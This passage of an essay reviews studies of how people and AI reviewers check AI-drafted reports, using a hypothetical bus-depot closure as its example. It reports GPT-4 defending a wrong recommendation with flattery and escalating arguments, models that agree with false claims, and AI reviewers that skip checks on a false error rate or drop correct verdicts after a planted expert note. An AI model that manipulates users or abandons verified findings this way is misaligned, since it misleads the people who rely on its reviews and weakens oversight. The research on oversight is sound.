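The reviewers who judged AI drafts most harshly had spent months on the same question themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. Each AI paper then went to an author of the original, who reviewed it as if for a leading AI conference. The reviewers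 gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and both were confident in rejecting them.

They raised objections that a general reader would struggle to come up with. One said the agent had apparently hand-picked the five main traits it studied. The other said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals that failed and concluding that no such signal could work. An outsider can follow that second objection once someone has stated it, but to raise it, a reviewer needs some idea of what else the agent could have tried.

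Knowing the question probably helped, but we can't tell from this test how much. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The papers were also poorly written. Even after the researchers asked for a more readable version, one reviewer called his "dense and heavily hedged", so these drafts lacked the polish that seems to have made Atlassian's readers less critical. There were also only two papers, both weak, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored just as well.

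Kirgis and colleagues raise that last problem about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted. Those reviewers spotted many of the same weaknesses but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The human experts knew which objections were fatal. That skill may be more useful to a board than finding many faults, because a list of 40 queries about the depot package is easy to answer without reconsidering the 3%.

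Reviewers who haven't worked on the question are far less consistent, even when people wrote the papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer who misses faults in an AI-drafted report might therefore have missed them if a colleague had written it.

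Experts can also find omissions when their field has a settled idea of what a document must contain. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts reviewed AI-drafted documents for regulators. They found wrong numbers, such as an effect that began after 7 hours but that the draft said began after 11, and claims that larger doses had larger effects when the data showed no such pattern. They also noticed missing group sizes, doses and control results, which made the documents unfit to submit. This is evidence against Williams's view that only redoing the work reveals an omission. However, nobody had planted the faults, so we don't know what the experts missed.

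Experience alone helped much less for three people who processed loans for a living. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), researchers changed the identity in 47 genuine documents from one consenting person to make files for three fictitious applicants. Each reviewer checked one file without knowing that it had been altered, and most of the documents raised no well-founded concern. The reviewers who did catch something did so by comparing details for consistency, not by seeing signs of editing. Three people are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and a forged file differs from a badly reasoned report. But a reviewer of the depot package could use the same method, such as by checking whether the 3% agrees with the ridership figures in the authority's last budget.

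### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Who reviewed | What was wrong | A finished document? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | 903 office workers | Planted: no adoption plan, wrong success measure | Yes | 22% and 15% less likely to flag the flaws after AI polish |
| Merali | Over 500 professionals | Nothing planted | No, they wrote with AI | About 4.35 out of 7 with any model |
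| Harvard D3 | Boston Consulting Group consultants | AI missed a point in the interviews | No, they wrote with AI | 84.5% right alone, 70.6% and 60% with AI |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Planted: 12 wrong ratings | No, single suggestions | 19.8% to 45.5% right when the AI was wrong |
| *For the record* | Human reviewers of medical notes | Speech-recognition errors | Yes | Significant errors cut from 63.6% to 7.8% |
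| *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* | 3 loan professionals | Planted: changed identities | Yes, a file of records | Most documents raised no supported concern |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Weak methods and conclusions, not planted | Yes | Both papers rejected |

Reviewers did best when they knew what the document should say before they read it. The authors who took part in Kirgis and colleagues' study had answered the question themselves, and the experts on regulatory documents knew what a submission has to include. Having the evidence available helped less reliably. The consultants had the interviews and the radiologists had the images, but many in both groups still followed the AI. This fits Fourie's worry that a draft does most harm to someone who hasn't yet thought the problem through.

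The difficulty of the faults could also explain much of this pattern. The radiologists had to overrule one specific rating at a time, and the loan processors had to notice details that didn't match. The agents' papers were bad in many ways, so a reviewer needed to find only one or two fatal problems to reject them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same faulty report to people who know the subject and people who don't. The radiology experiment came closest to doing this. Its more experienced radiologists were right roughly twice as often as the less experienced ones, but still less than half the time.

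Very little of this evidence concerns a faulty assumption in a finished report. Atlassian's proposal comes nearest, because a plan with no way of attracting visitors assumes that employees will find the site on their own. But any attentive reader could question that assumption just by reading the proposal. The 3% fall in ridership would be a harder test, since the evidence against it is outside the report. Omissions are also hard for AI reviewers to catch. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

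Researchers may plant so few bad assumptions because such faults are hard to score. A wrong total has one correction, but a reviewer who doubts the 3% could ask for more years of data, suggest 1%, or reject the whole forecast. Someone has to decide in advance which of these counts as finding the fault. Atlassian left that decision to a language model. A test with the depot package would also need a version in which the 3% is well supported, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to every forecast would get a perfect score.

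## Does it help to question the drafting AI, or to bring in a second one?

A reviewer who doubts the 3% figure in the depot package can question the AI system that drafted it, ask the official to do so, or have a second AI read the package. Any of these takes minutes, which is useful when she has to vote on Monday. Questioning the drafting AI is a poor way to test an assumption, because models sometimes defend wrong answers or abandon right ones. A second AI can be good at finding checkable errors, but it will probably accept the report's framing unless somebody gives it other evidence or a different question.

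### Arguing with GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. They had to recommend a brand for investment, apparently the same task on which consultants had done worse with GPT-4 than without it. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. When they objected further, it used a wider mix of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". State of AI, a business website, quotes a reply that praised a consultant's "sharp eye for detail".

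Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, also reports 244 consultants and counts 132 attempts at validation. Most likely, 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its answers.

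The number of prompts fits that explanation. Lijo reports that the two groups that did the brand task with GPT-4 took an average of 26 and 31 minutes. If 72 people had sent all 4,339 prompts, each would have sent about 60, or roughly two a minute. If 244 people sent them, the average is about 18 each, which is more plausible. If this is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model, which may be a bigger problem than how it replied to those who did.

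The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but weaker evidence that the replies changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require a comparison with consultants whose model answered neutrally, and Walsh describes none. Some of the escalation may also have been GPT-4 doing what it was asked, since a consultant who asks for a justification should expect more figures. However, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data that nobody had requested.

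Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. His objection about the model's age is strong. His doubt about the answer is weaker, because most consultants working without AI chose the brand that the designers considered right. A model, like a student, should defend a right answer, but the researchers picked a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so they couldn't show whether it defends its wrong answers harder than its right ones.

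Newer models are persuasive when told to persuade. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. The models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Nobody in that study was reviewing a report, and Tadepalli argues that such effects haven't carried over from studies to the real world.

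Research described by Temple Law School (2025) tested eight ways to instruct a model to persuade. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, but up to 30% of the facts it gave were wrong. If the drafting AI answers a question about the 3% with a page of ridership statistics, the reviewer will probably find the answer more convincing, but she will have to check those statistics as well as the original figure.

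### When the model gives way

Models can also agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Inc. Russia reports that a study in the journal Scientific Reports tested seven models with 100 false statements. When the researchers repeated a statement up to 50 times in one conversation, ChatGPT 3.5 agreed in 12.3% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%.

The researchers then tried a sequence of 33 prompts that ran from calm disagreement to insults. Most of the models agreed less often than before, and ChatGPT 3.5's rate fell to 2.6%. But the rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, rose from 1% to 22.2%. That figure may be too high, because DeepSeek-R1 often replied with sarcasm and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a reply counted as agreement.

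Some of these statements were obviously false, such as "cheese is green", so a model had good reason to reject them. The models agreed somewhat more often with ambiguous claims, such as that coffee stunts growth, which made up 18% of the statements but 23.4% of the agreements. A ten-year ridership forecast is even more ambiguous, so a model might abandon the 3% figure more readily than an obvious fact. DeepSeek-R1 was the newest of the seven models, and today's models could be better or worse.

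A reviewer can learn whether an assumption is sound from the model's reply only if the model tends to reply differently when the assumption is bad. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the 3% assumption is badly founded. If the model would defend it nine times out of ten whether or not it was sound, a defence leaves her estimate at 30%. If the model concedes to every objection, a concession also leaves it at 30%.

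Now suppose the drafter concedes 40% of the time when the figure is bad and 10% of the time when it is sound. A concession would raise her estimate of the chance that the figure is bad to about 63% (0.12 out of 0.19), and a defence would lower it to about 22% (0.18 out of 0.81). She doesn't know the drafter's actual rates, but she can get a rough idea by objecting to something she knows is right. If the drafter concedes that too, its concession on the 3% is weak evidence that the figure is bad.

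She will learn more from questions whose answers she can check. If she asks "Are you sure about the 3%?", the AI tends to defend the figure or apologise. Asking "Which years of ridership did you use?" leads her to a file, and asking "What would the closure save if ridership fell by 1% a year?" produces a calculation that someone else can repeat. Walsh reports that the researchers similarly advise people to check facts outside the chat. The reviewer still has to know which questions to ask, and none of these would reveal the shared depot.

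### Critics and debates

The reviewer could ask a second model, which researchers call a critique model, to find faults in the draft instead of arguing with the drafter. This can help because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A board member might never add up the itemised savings, but once the critique lists their total as 3.7 million dollars, she can confirm it in a minute.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than either of them decides. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's false claims, since it wins by doing so. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. The BCG employees questioning GPT-4 were in much the same position as a consultancy judge, because nobody was arguing the other side.

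Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, traces debate to the problem of supervising AI systems at scale. He reports that debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the task and on how much the judge doesn't know. Later research on debate among several models found that voting often explains more of the improvement than the debate does, and that similar models can become less confident in correct answers after reading each other's.

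A debate between models is also limited by the question it starts with. If one model argues for closing depot A and another for closing depot B, each may thoroughly expose the other's bad figures, but neither would help its case by mentioning that the city could keep both depots and share one. Someone would have to assign a debater to argue against closing either depot, and that person would already have started to question the framing.

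AI critics find some faults that people miss. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4 could identify certain flaws of this kind. But in Litvak's test, the seven planted faults that every AI system missed were all omissions, so AI critics seem least reliable on the kind of fault that human reviewers also find hardest to see.

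### Telling an AI reviewer that the drafter is reliable

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when it believes the drafter makes few mistakes, as his model of checking predicts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted short briefs, each giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed them and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check all nine figures in a brief.

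The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore came to 27 minutes and was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic. It checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs when the rate was 2%, and every line of every brief once the rate reached 10%. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although his model predicts that checking rises gradually.

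Lijo then gave the AI reviewer a false error rate. Of the 40 draft briefs, 12 (30%) had a wrong figure. When given the true rate, the reviewer let none of these through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about 7 fewer of the 9 lookups on average and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. It missed 9 of the 12 faulty briefs, so a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of all briefs. Skipping lookups saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, against an expected loss of 135 minutes.

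The AI reviewer followed what its instructions implied, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so its judgement was fine, but its instructions gave it a bad reason not to look. Rastogi and colleagues put online workers in a similar position by overstating an AI's accuracy.

Warning the AI reviewer barely helped. When Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, it still passed 7 of the 12 faulty briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% rate was unverified but checked nothing.

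The test used one AI reviewer from the same family as the drafter, and Lijo told it exactly what errors cost. The planted faults were wrong figures whose exact values were in a public filing, not questionable assumptions. Still, the result suggests that an organisation shouldn't count an AI review as a check without knowing what the reviewer looked up, since all 40 briefs could truthfully have been labelled "Reviewed by AI".

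Review can also be a waste. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate test on 20 of its drafts, the AI reviewer, which wasn't told the error rate, checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

### Looking at the evidence and deferring anyway

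The AI reviewer in Lijo's test failed because it didn't check the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that AI reviewers can also check the work, find the right answer and then abandon it. They gave four models tools to inspect the result of another AI's task and asked them to judge whether the task was complete. They then repeated the test with a false note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

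The note led AI reviewers to overturn up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, a reviewer confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, but then followed the note in marking the job incomplete. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

The two most capable models in the test were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026. In roughly 70% of their harmful reversals, the model investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. They also reversed somewhat more often when they had investigated for longer. This correlation is weak, at a little over 0.2, and may arise because hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

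A note that stated something as fact influenced the AI reviewer far more than one that asked it to check the same thing. Notes also had more influence when they were worded confidently rather than tentatively, and when they came from a domain expert rather than a previous AI reviewer. If the official sends the package to an AI reviewer with the message "finance has confirmed the ridership forecast", she may get a review that agrees with finance. She would do better to ask whether the ridership counts support the forecast.

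Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, but the AI reviewer in this experiment had tools to check the work. Deferring would be more reasonable on the 3% ridership assumption, because nothing the reviewer can look up will settle ridership over the next ten years. Brown and colleagues suspect that the note had less effect where the work was easy to verify, though they didn't measure this directly. If so, AI reviewers will be most easily swayed on assumptions.

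The AI reviewers were generally easier to talk into rejecting good work than into approving bad work, which is probably the safer mistake for a transport board. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note claiming success. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect of the notes but never removed it, and they also made the AI reviewers ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake.

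### Should an AI reviewer be able to overrule the drafter?

An organisation that uses an AI reviewer also has to decide how to handle the reviewer's objections. Ali tested two rules for this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model reviewed proposals that picked one of seven policies. The chosen policy had to be the best for everyone together among those that respected a limit protecting one group.

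Under the first rule, the AI reviewer's recommendation automatically replaced the proposal, and each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with incorrect ones. Ali's second rule, the evidence gate, accepted a replacement only if the AI reviewer showed, in a form software could check, that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't. Applied to the same reviews, the gate replaced no correct proposals with incorrect ones, and it was just as good at replacing proposals that broke the limit with the best option.

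As Ali acknowledges, the gate blocks every improvement to a proposal that respects the limit but isn't the best option. This hardly mattered on the policy tasks, because the models rarely found the best option. They were much better at finding it on a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, and there the gate lowered the share of such proposals that ended up at the best option by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

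Closing depot A is this kind of proposal. It saves money and breaks no rule, but sharing the depot would be better. An AI reviewer that can raise only problems it can prove would get the savings total corrected, but the report would still recommend closing the depot.

The transport board doesn't need to choose between these rules, because it can treat the AI reviewer's comments as advice. A bad objection then takes some time to read but doesn't block a good decision. That time may be considerable if the AI reviewer mixes serious weaknesses in with many minor complaints, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

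Ali also gave the models an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or pass the case on. With the same instructions, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, while Mistral replaced all 48 with worse ones. Neither passed any cases on. Both models are small and far behind today's best, so the exact rates don't apply to those. But an organisation that swaps one AI reviewer for another should test the new one on reports known to be good as well as on bad ones.

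### AI help for human reviewers

The largest experiment on AI and human review took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received over 24,000 papers. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to criticise the paper or draft the review.

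The choice of policy made almost no difference to the outcome. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores and reviewers' confidence were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the people overseeing the process rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. These violations make the comparison less clear but probably don't explain the result, because 91.5% of the permissive group reported some use, 69 percentage points more than the group under the ban. However, only some reviewers answered the survey, and those who had broken the rules had a reason not to answer.

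The trial is weak evidence about decision reports for other reasons. The papers were research submissions, not AI-drafted recommendations, and nobody planted faults in them to measure how often reviewers caught them. Acceptance rates could also be identical even if AI help changed individual decisions, leading reviewers to reject some weak papers and accept some good ones that they would otherwise have misjudged. Most importantly, the policy let reviewers use AI to help with reading and writing but not with criticism, which is the help the transport board needs.

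Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier trial at another conference, ICLR 2025, in which an AI system commented on the reviews instead of the papers. The trial covered over 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their work. Evaluators who didn't know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative. A transport authority could copy this by having its reviewer write down her objections before the AI asks, for instance, what evidence would change her mind about the 3%.

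### What the second AI has to work with

Whether a second AI can find the faults in the depot package depends largely on what it receives.

| What the second AI gets | What it could find |
|---|---|
| The 40 pages | The wrong total, and the lack of any support for the 3% |
| The 40 pages and a search engine | The nonexistent study, and perhaps cities that share depots |
| The ridership counts and the spreadsheet | That ridership fell about 1.1% a year over ten years, and what closure saves at that rate |
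| The city's aim of spending less on depots, without the package | Options other than closure, including sharing |

An AI reviewer with only the 40 pages can still help by listing every claim the package doesn't support. The list may be long, and a model that has read a confident report could overlook claims the report treats as settled. If it also has the ridership counts, it can test the 3% figure instead of judging how reasonable it sounds.

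Using a different company's model probably adds less than people expect, since models can lean the same way, as they did in the trendslop study. Suppose two models would each overlook the shared depot 80% of the time. Both would overlook it 64% of the time if their oversights were unrelated, and 80% of the time if they always overlooked the same things. A reviewer who sees the two models agree can't tell which case applies. Giving the original model the raw data may be a better check than giving a new model the same 40 pages.

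The method in the last row of the table is the easiest way to test the framing. A model given the city's aim, rather than the question of which depot to close, isn't influenced by the draft. It may produce ten options, several of them useless, so somebody who knows the city will have to go through them. It helps if that person isn't the official who commissioned the package. If she also writes the second AI's instructions, she may well repeat the original framing by asking whether depot A is the right one to close.

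## Which changes to the report and to the review help?

A city can also improve the review without a second AI, by changing what the depot package contains or what the reviewer has to do before she approves it. A good design makes her reject more bad claims without rejecting more good ones. Many designs increase both kinds of rejection. Those in the second experiment that Collins criticises, for example, made people less likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

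One simple measure is the share of sound claims that people accept minus the share of flawed claims they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

### Writing a reason for every decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) widened this gap in *Think Before You Accept* by making people explain their decisions. University students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each proposal. The researchers had instructed it to make four of them bad. One cited an invented theory with invented references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misread what the results would mean, and one put the hypothesis after a long background section.

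In one group, 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion. They accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Another 64 students also had to write a brief reason for each decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, a gap of 45 points.

The reasons were often poor. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary". A manager would learn little from these reasons about how carefully the students had thought. The students were anonymous, so the improvement probably didn't come from fear of a bad mark. Perhaps having to write anything made them reread the suggestion.

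Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to do extra work only for the figures they flagged. Tao and colleagues' students, by contrast, had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that a sign-off form should ask for as much work to approve an assumption as to challenge it, rather than offering a tick box for approval and a blank page for objections.

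Writing reasons takes time. Among students who didn't accept all eight suggestions, the median time for the whole set rose from about two minutes to about five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. If the depot package contains 200 claims, writing a reason for each would add over an hour. The board would have to require reasons only for the few claims that the recommendation depends on.

The students also had advantages that the depot reviewer lacks. They knew the proposals because they had written them, and they received the suggestions as a list of eight separate items. None of the flaws was an unsupported forecast like the 3% fall in ridership, though the irrelevant data and the misread results were also faults of reasoning.

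### Naming the assumptions

Somebody has to find the assumptions before anyone can decide which claims deserve a written reason. Intelligence analysts do this with a key assumptions check, in which they list what a judgment takes for granted and ask whether each item holds.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 214 online participants. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. For five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying city council minutes, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and their drafts had the same fault.

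One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", meaning the acceptance of faulty drafts. It reduced overreliance compared with the "what if" prompt, but the difference between the assumptions prompt and no prompt could have been due to chance.

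The adjusted results, which allow for differences between people and tasks, are harder to interpret. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both prompts, the group with no prompt and the "what if" group. In the adjusted results, this order is reversed, and the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback are less than half those of the group with no prompt. People also did better on the faulty drafts in the adjusted results, although they did worse on them in the raw results.

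The analysis may have treated inaccurate feedback as the outcome, and this one mistake would explain both reversals. The adjusted result would then favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt. This is a guess, and the paper presents the result as lower accuracy. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence that naming assumptions either helps or harms.

Participants also had help that a board member wouldn't have. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written multiple-choice answers for the assumptions prompt, so participants could recognise an assumption without having to think of one themselves, though they could also type their own. In separate interviews, the prompt helped one person notice that the plan put one group's interests first, which the task hadn't asked for. That is a framing fault, and the depot reviewer would benefit from checking for it too.

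Participants' helpfulness ratings for the two prompts didn't differ significantly, so they don't support Ghosh and colleagues' claim that users found the "what if" prompt more helpful, even though it worked less well. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but didn't give better feedback when they had both. Of the 12 people interviewed, who tried each prompt separately, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred "what if". One of the other two called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful".

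### The value at which the recommendation flips

A list of assumptions is more useful if it gives each assumption's source and its flip value, the value at which the recommendation would change.

Here is how that could work for the depot, with invented figures. Closing depot A costs $30 million once, for redundancy pay, clearing the site and moving the buses. If ridership falls by 3% a year, closure then saves an average of $3.7 million a year for ten years. If ridership falls more slowly, the city has to keep more buses and rent space for them, which reduces the yearly saving by $0.7 million for each percentage point. If r is the yearly fall in per cent, the city's total gain over ten years, in millions of dollars, is:

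10 × [3.7 − 0.7 × (3 − r)] − 30

| Yearly fall in ridership | Average yearly saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.7 million | $7 million |
| 2.5% | $3.35 million | $3.5 million |
| 2% | $3.0 million | 0 |
| 1.1% | $2.37 million | a loss of $6.3 million |

The flip value is 2%, so the package could print one line: "Ridership is forecast to fall 3% a year, based on the last three years of counts. Closure loses money if the fall is below 2% a year. The ten-year average is 1.1%." The reviewer then only needs to judge whether the fall will stay above 2%, without knowing the right forecast, and the ten-year average gives her a reason to doubt that it will.

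A flip value can also falsely reassure her, because it holds only if everything else in the calculation is right. With the 3% forecast, the one-off cost could rise by 23%, to $37 million, before closure stopped paying for itself. Each assumption seems to have plenty of room for error when considered alone, but a cost just 10% higher, at $33 million, raises the flip value for ridership from 2% to about 2.4%, closer to the 3% forecast. A small table that varies both figures together would show this.

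If the AI system left out the one-off cost, closure would save money even if ridership never fell, and the list would have no flip value for ridership. The calculation also compares closing the depot with only one alternative, doing nothing. Sharing the depot might be better than closing it at every rate in the table, and the flip values would not show this.

An AI system can rerun a calculation like this in seconds, so including flip values mostly just adds a few lines to the first page. The argument for them rests on arithmetic, though, and it would take a trial to show that busy board members use them.

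### Letting the reviewer change the figures

If the reviewer had the calculation, she could change the 3% herself. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 18 people and three versions of an AI data analyst. One was an ordinary chat. The other two listed the AI's assumptions, either step by step or all at the start, and let people edit them and rerun the analysis.

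The AI made two mistakes in each task, and many of the mistakes across tasks were bad assumptions about the data. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it overlooked the company's sub-brands. Participants knew their job was to find such mistakes, but they said they had finished while a mistake remained in 13 of 36 tasks with the chat, 10 with the version that listed everything at the start, and 8 with the step-by-step version.

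These differences could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 13 in 36 and 8 in 36, the researchers would have needed roughly 160 tasks per version for a good chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore can't rule out a useful improvement. Participants felt more in control with the editable versions and found checking easier, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured no significant improvement in mistakes caught or time taken.

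When people changed an early assumption, the system also regenerated the later steps and discarded any changes they had already made there. One participant worried about having to reread everything after each small change. A board would do better with a simple spreadsheet that lets it change a few figures, especially since the people in this study checked the results mainly by reading code.

### Several options instead of one recommendation

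Letting reviewers edit the ridership figure wouldn't give them any new options to consider. Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that systems should support decisions without necessarily recommending anything. A system could rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, then give evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine. The depot package would then have one page each on closing depot A, sharing it, and leasing part of it, with no recommendation at the top.

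Two research teams have tested parts of this proposal, with conflicting results. In the two experiments in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people made more accurate decisions when given evidence about each option than when given an ordinary recommendation and explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, but rejected correct advice slightly more often.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested Miller's idea and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. They were paid £3, plus up to £6 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation, evidence, or both. The group that tested Miller's idea could click to see the evidence for and against. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

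The results may differ because the later experiment hid the evidence by default, while the earlier one showed some of it. If so, a board member is also unlikely to open an appendix on sharing the depot. The earlier task was also simpler, since people sorted houses into three price bands using six facts. And each participant made only four estimates, so luck would have had a large effect on their score.

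Both teams used predictions with known answers and a fixed list of possible answers. Neither tested whether a longer list makes people notice a missing option. Miller's system could make that problem worse, because ruling out unlikely options is a framing decision. If the AI system ruled out the option of sharing before the board saw the list, the rest of the report would still look balanced.

### Sources, explanations and warnings

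Reviewers use evidence more when it is easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. They report evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without a forcing function. In the depot package, a paragraph on why the system used three years of counts takes a lot of work to verify, while a link that opens the ten-year table at the right row takes seconds to check.

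*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 308 people received difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. When the answers came with sources, people relied more on the correct ones and less on the wrong ones. So sources, like written reasons, seem to help people tell good claims from bad.

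Explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers the same experiment. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but a fluent AI draft may contain no contradictions. A board that asks for the 3% to be explained further may therefore get a persuasive explanation and become more likely to approve the figure.

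The Theta experiment used questions with right answers, whereas the depot reviewer has to judge a forecast of ridership over the next ten years. She can't confirm the forecast by checking a source, but she can find out that the 3% came from three years of counts, which in this case would be enough to make her suspicious.

Warnings are the easiest change to make, and probably the weakest. The same review describes an experiment in which three interventions made people rely less on wrong advice in some cases. But the interventions generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after making bad decisions. The review concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. In Tao and colleagues' study, all the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't write reasons still accepted most of the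 flawed suggestions.

### Thinking before reading

Another approach is to delay the AI's answer. Kornowicz describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people got the AI's recommendation only when they asked for it or after a wait. They relied less on wrong advice, but performed no better overall than people who got an ordinary recommendation and explanation. Ghosh and colleagues add that the steps that most reduced overreliance were also those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

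During the delay, before opening the package, the reviewer could spend ten minutes writing down how she would state the problem, which options she would expect and roughly how much closing a depot might save. If she listed sharing the depot with the coach company, she would notice when the package didn't mention it. She could also compare her own estimate of the savings with the 4 million dollars.

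This fits the earlier finding that reviewers did best when they already knew what the document should contain. But those reviewers had studied the subject for months or years, and ten minutes of guessing won't give a new board member the same knowledge. She could also become attached to her own estimate and reject a better one, the mistake Collins considers more common with good statistical forecasts. She should probably write down options and questions, and treat any figures as rough.

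An AI that asks a reviewer to reflect may help less than one that gives answers. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an online trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI, a second could choose to use a chatbot, and a third had to consult the chatbot before answering. The fourth group also had to consult a chatbot, but theirs avoided giving answers and encouraged them to think about the question.

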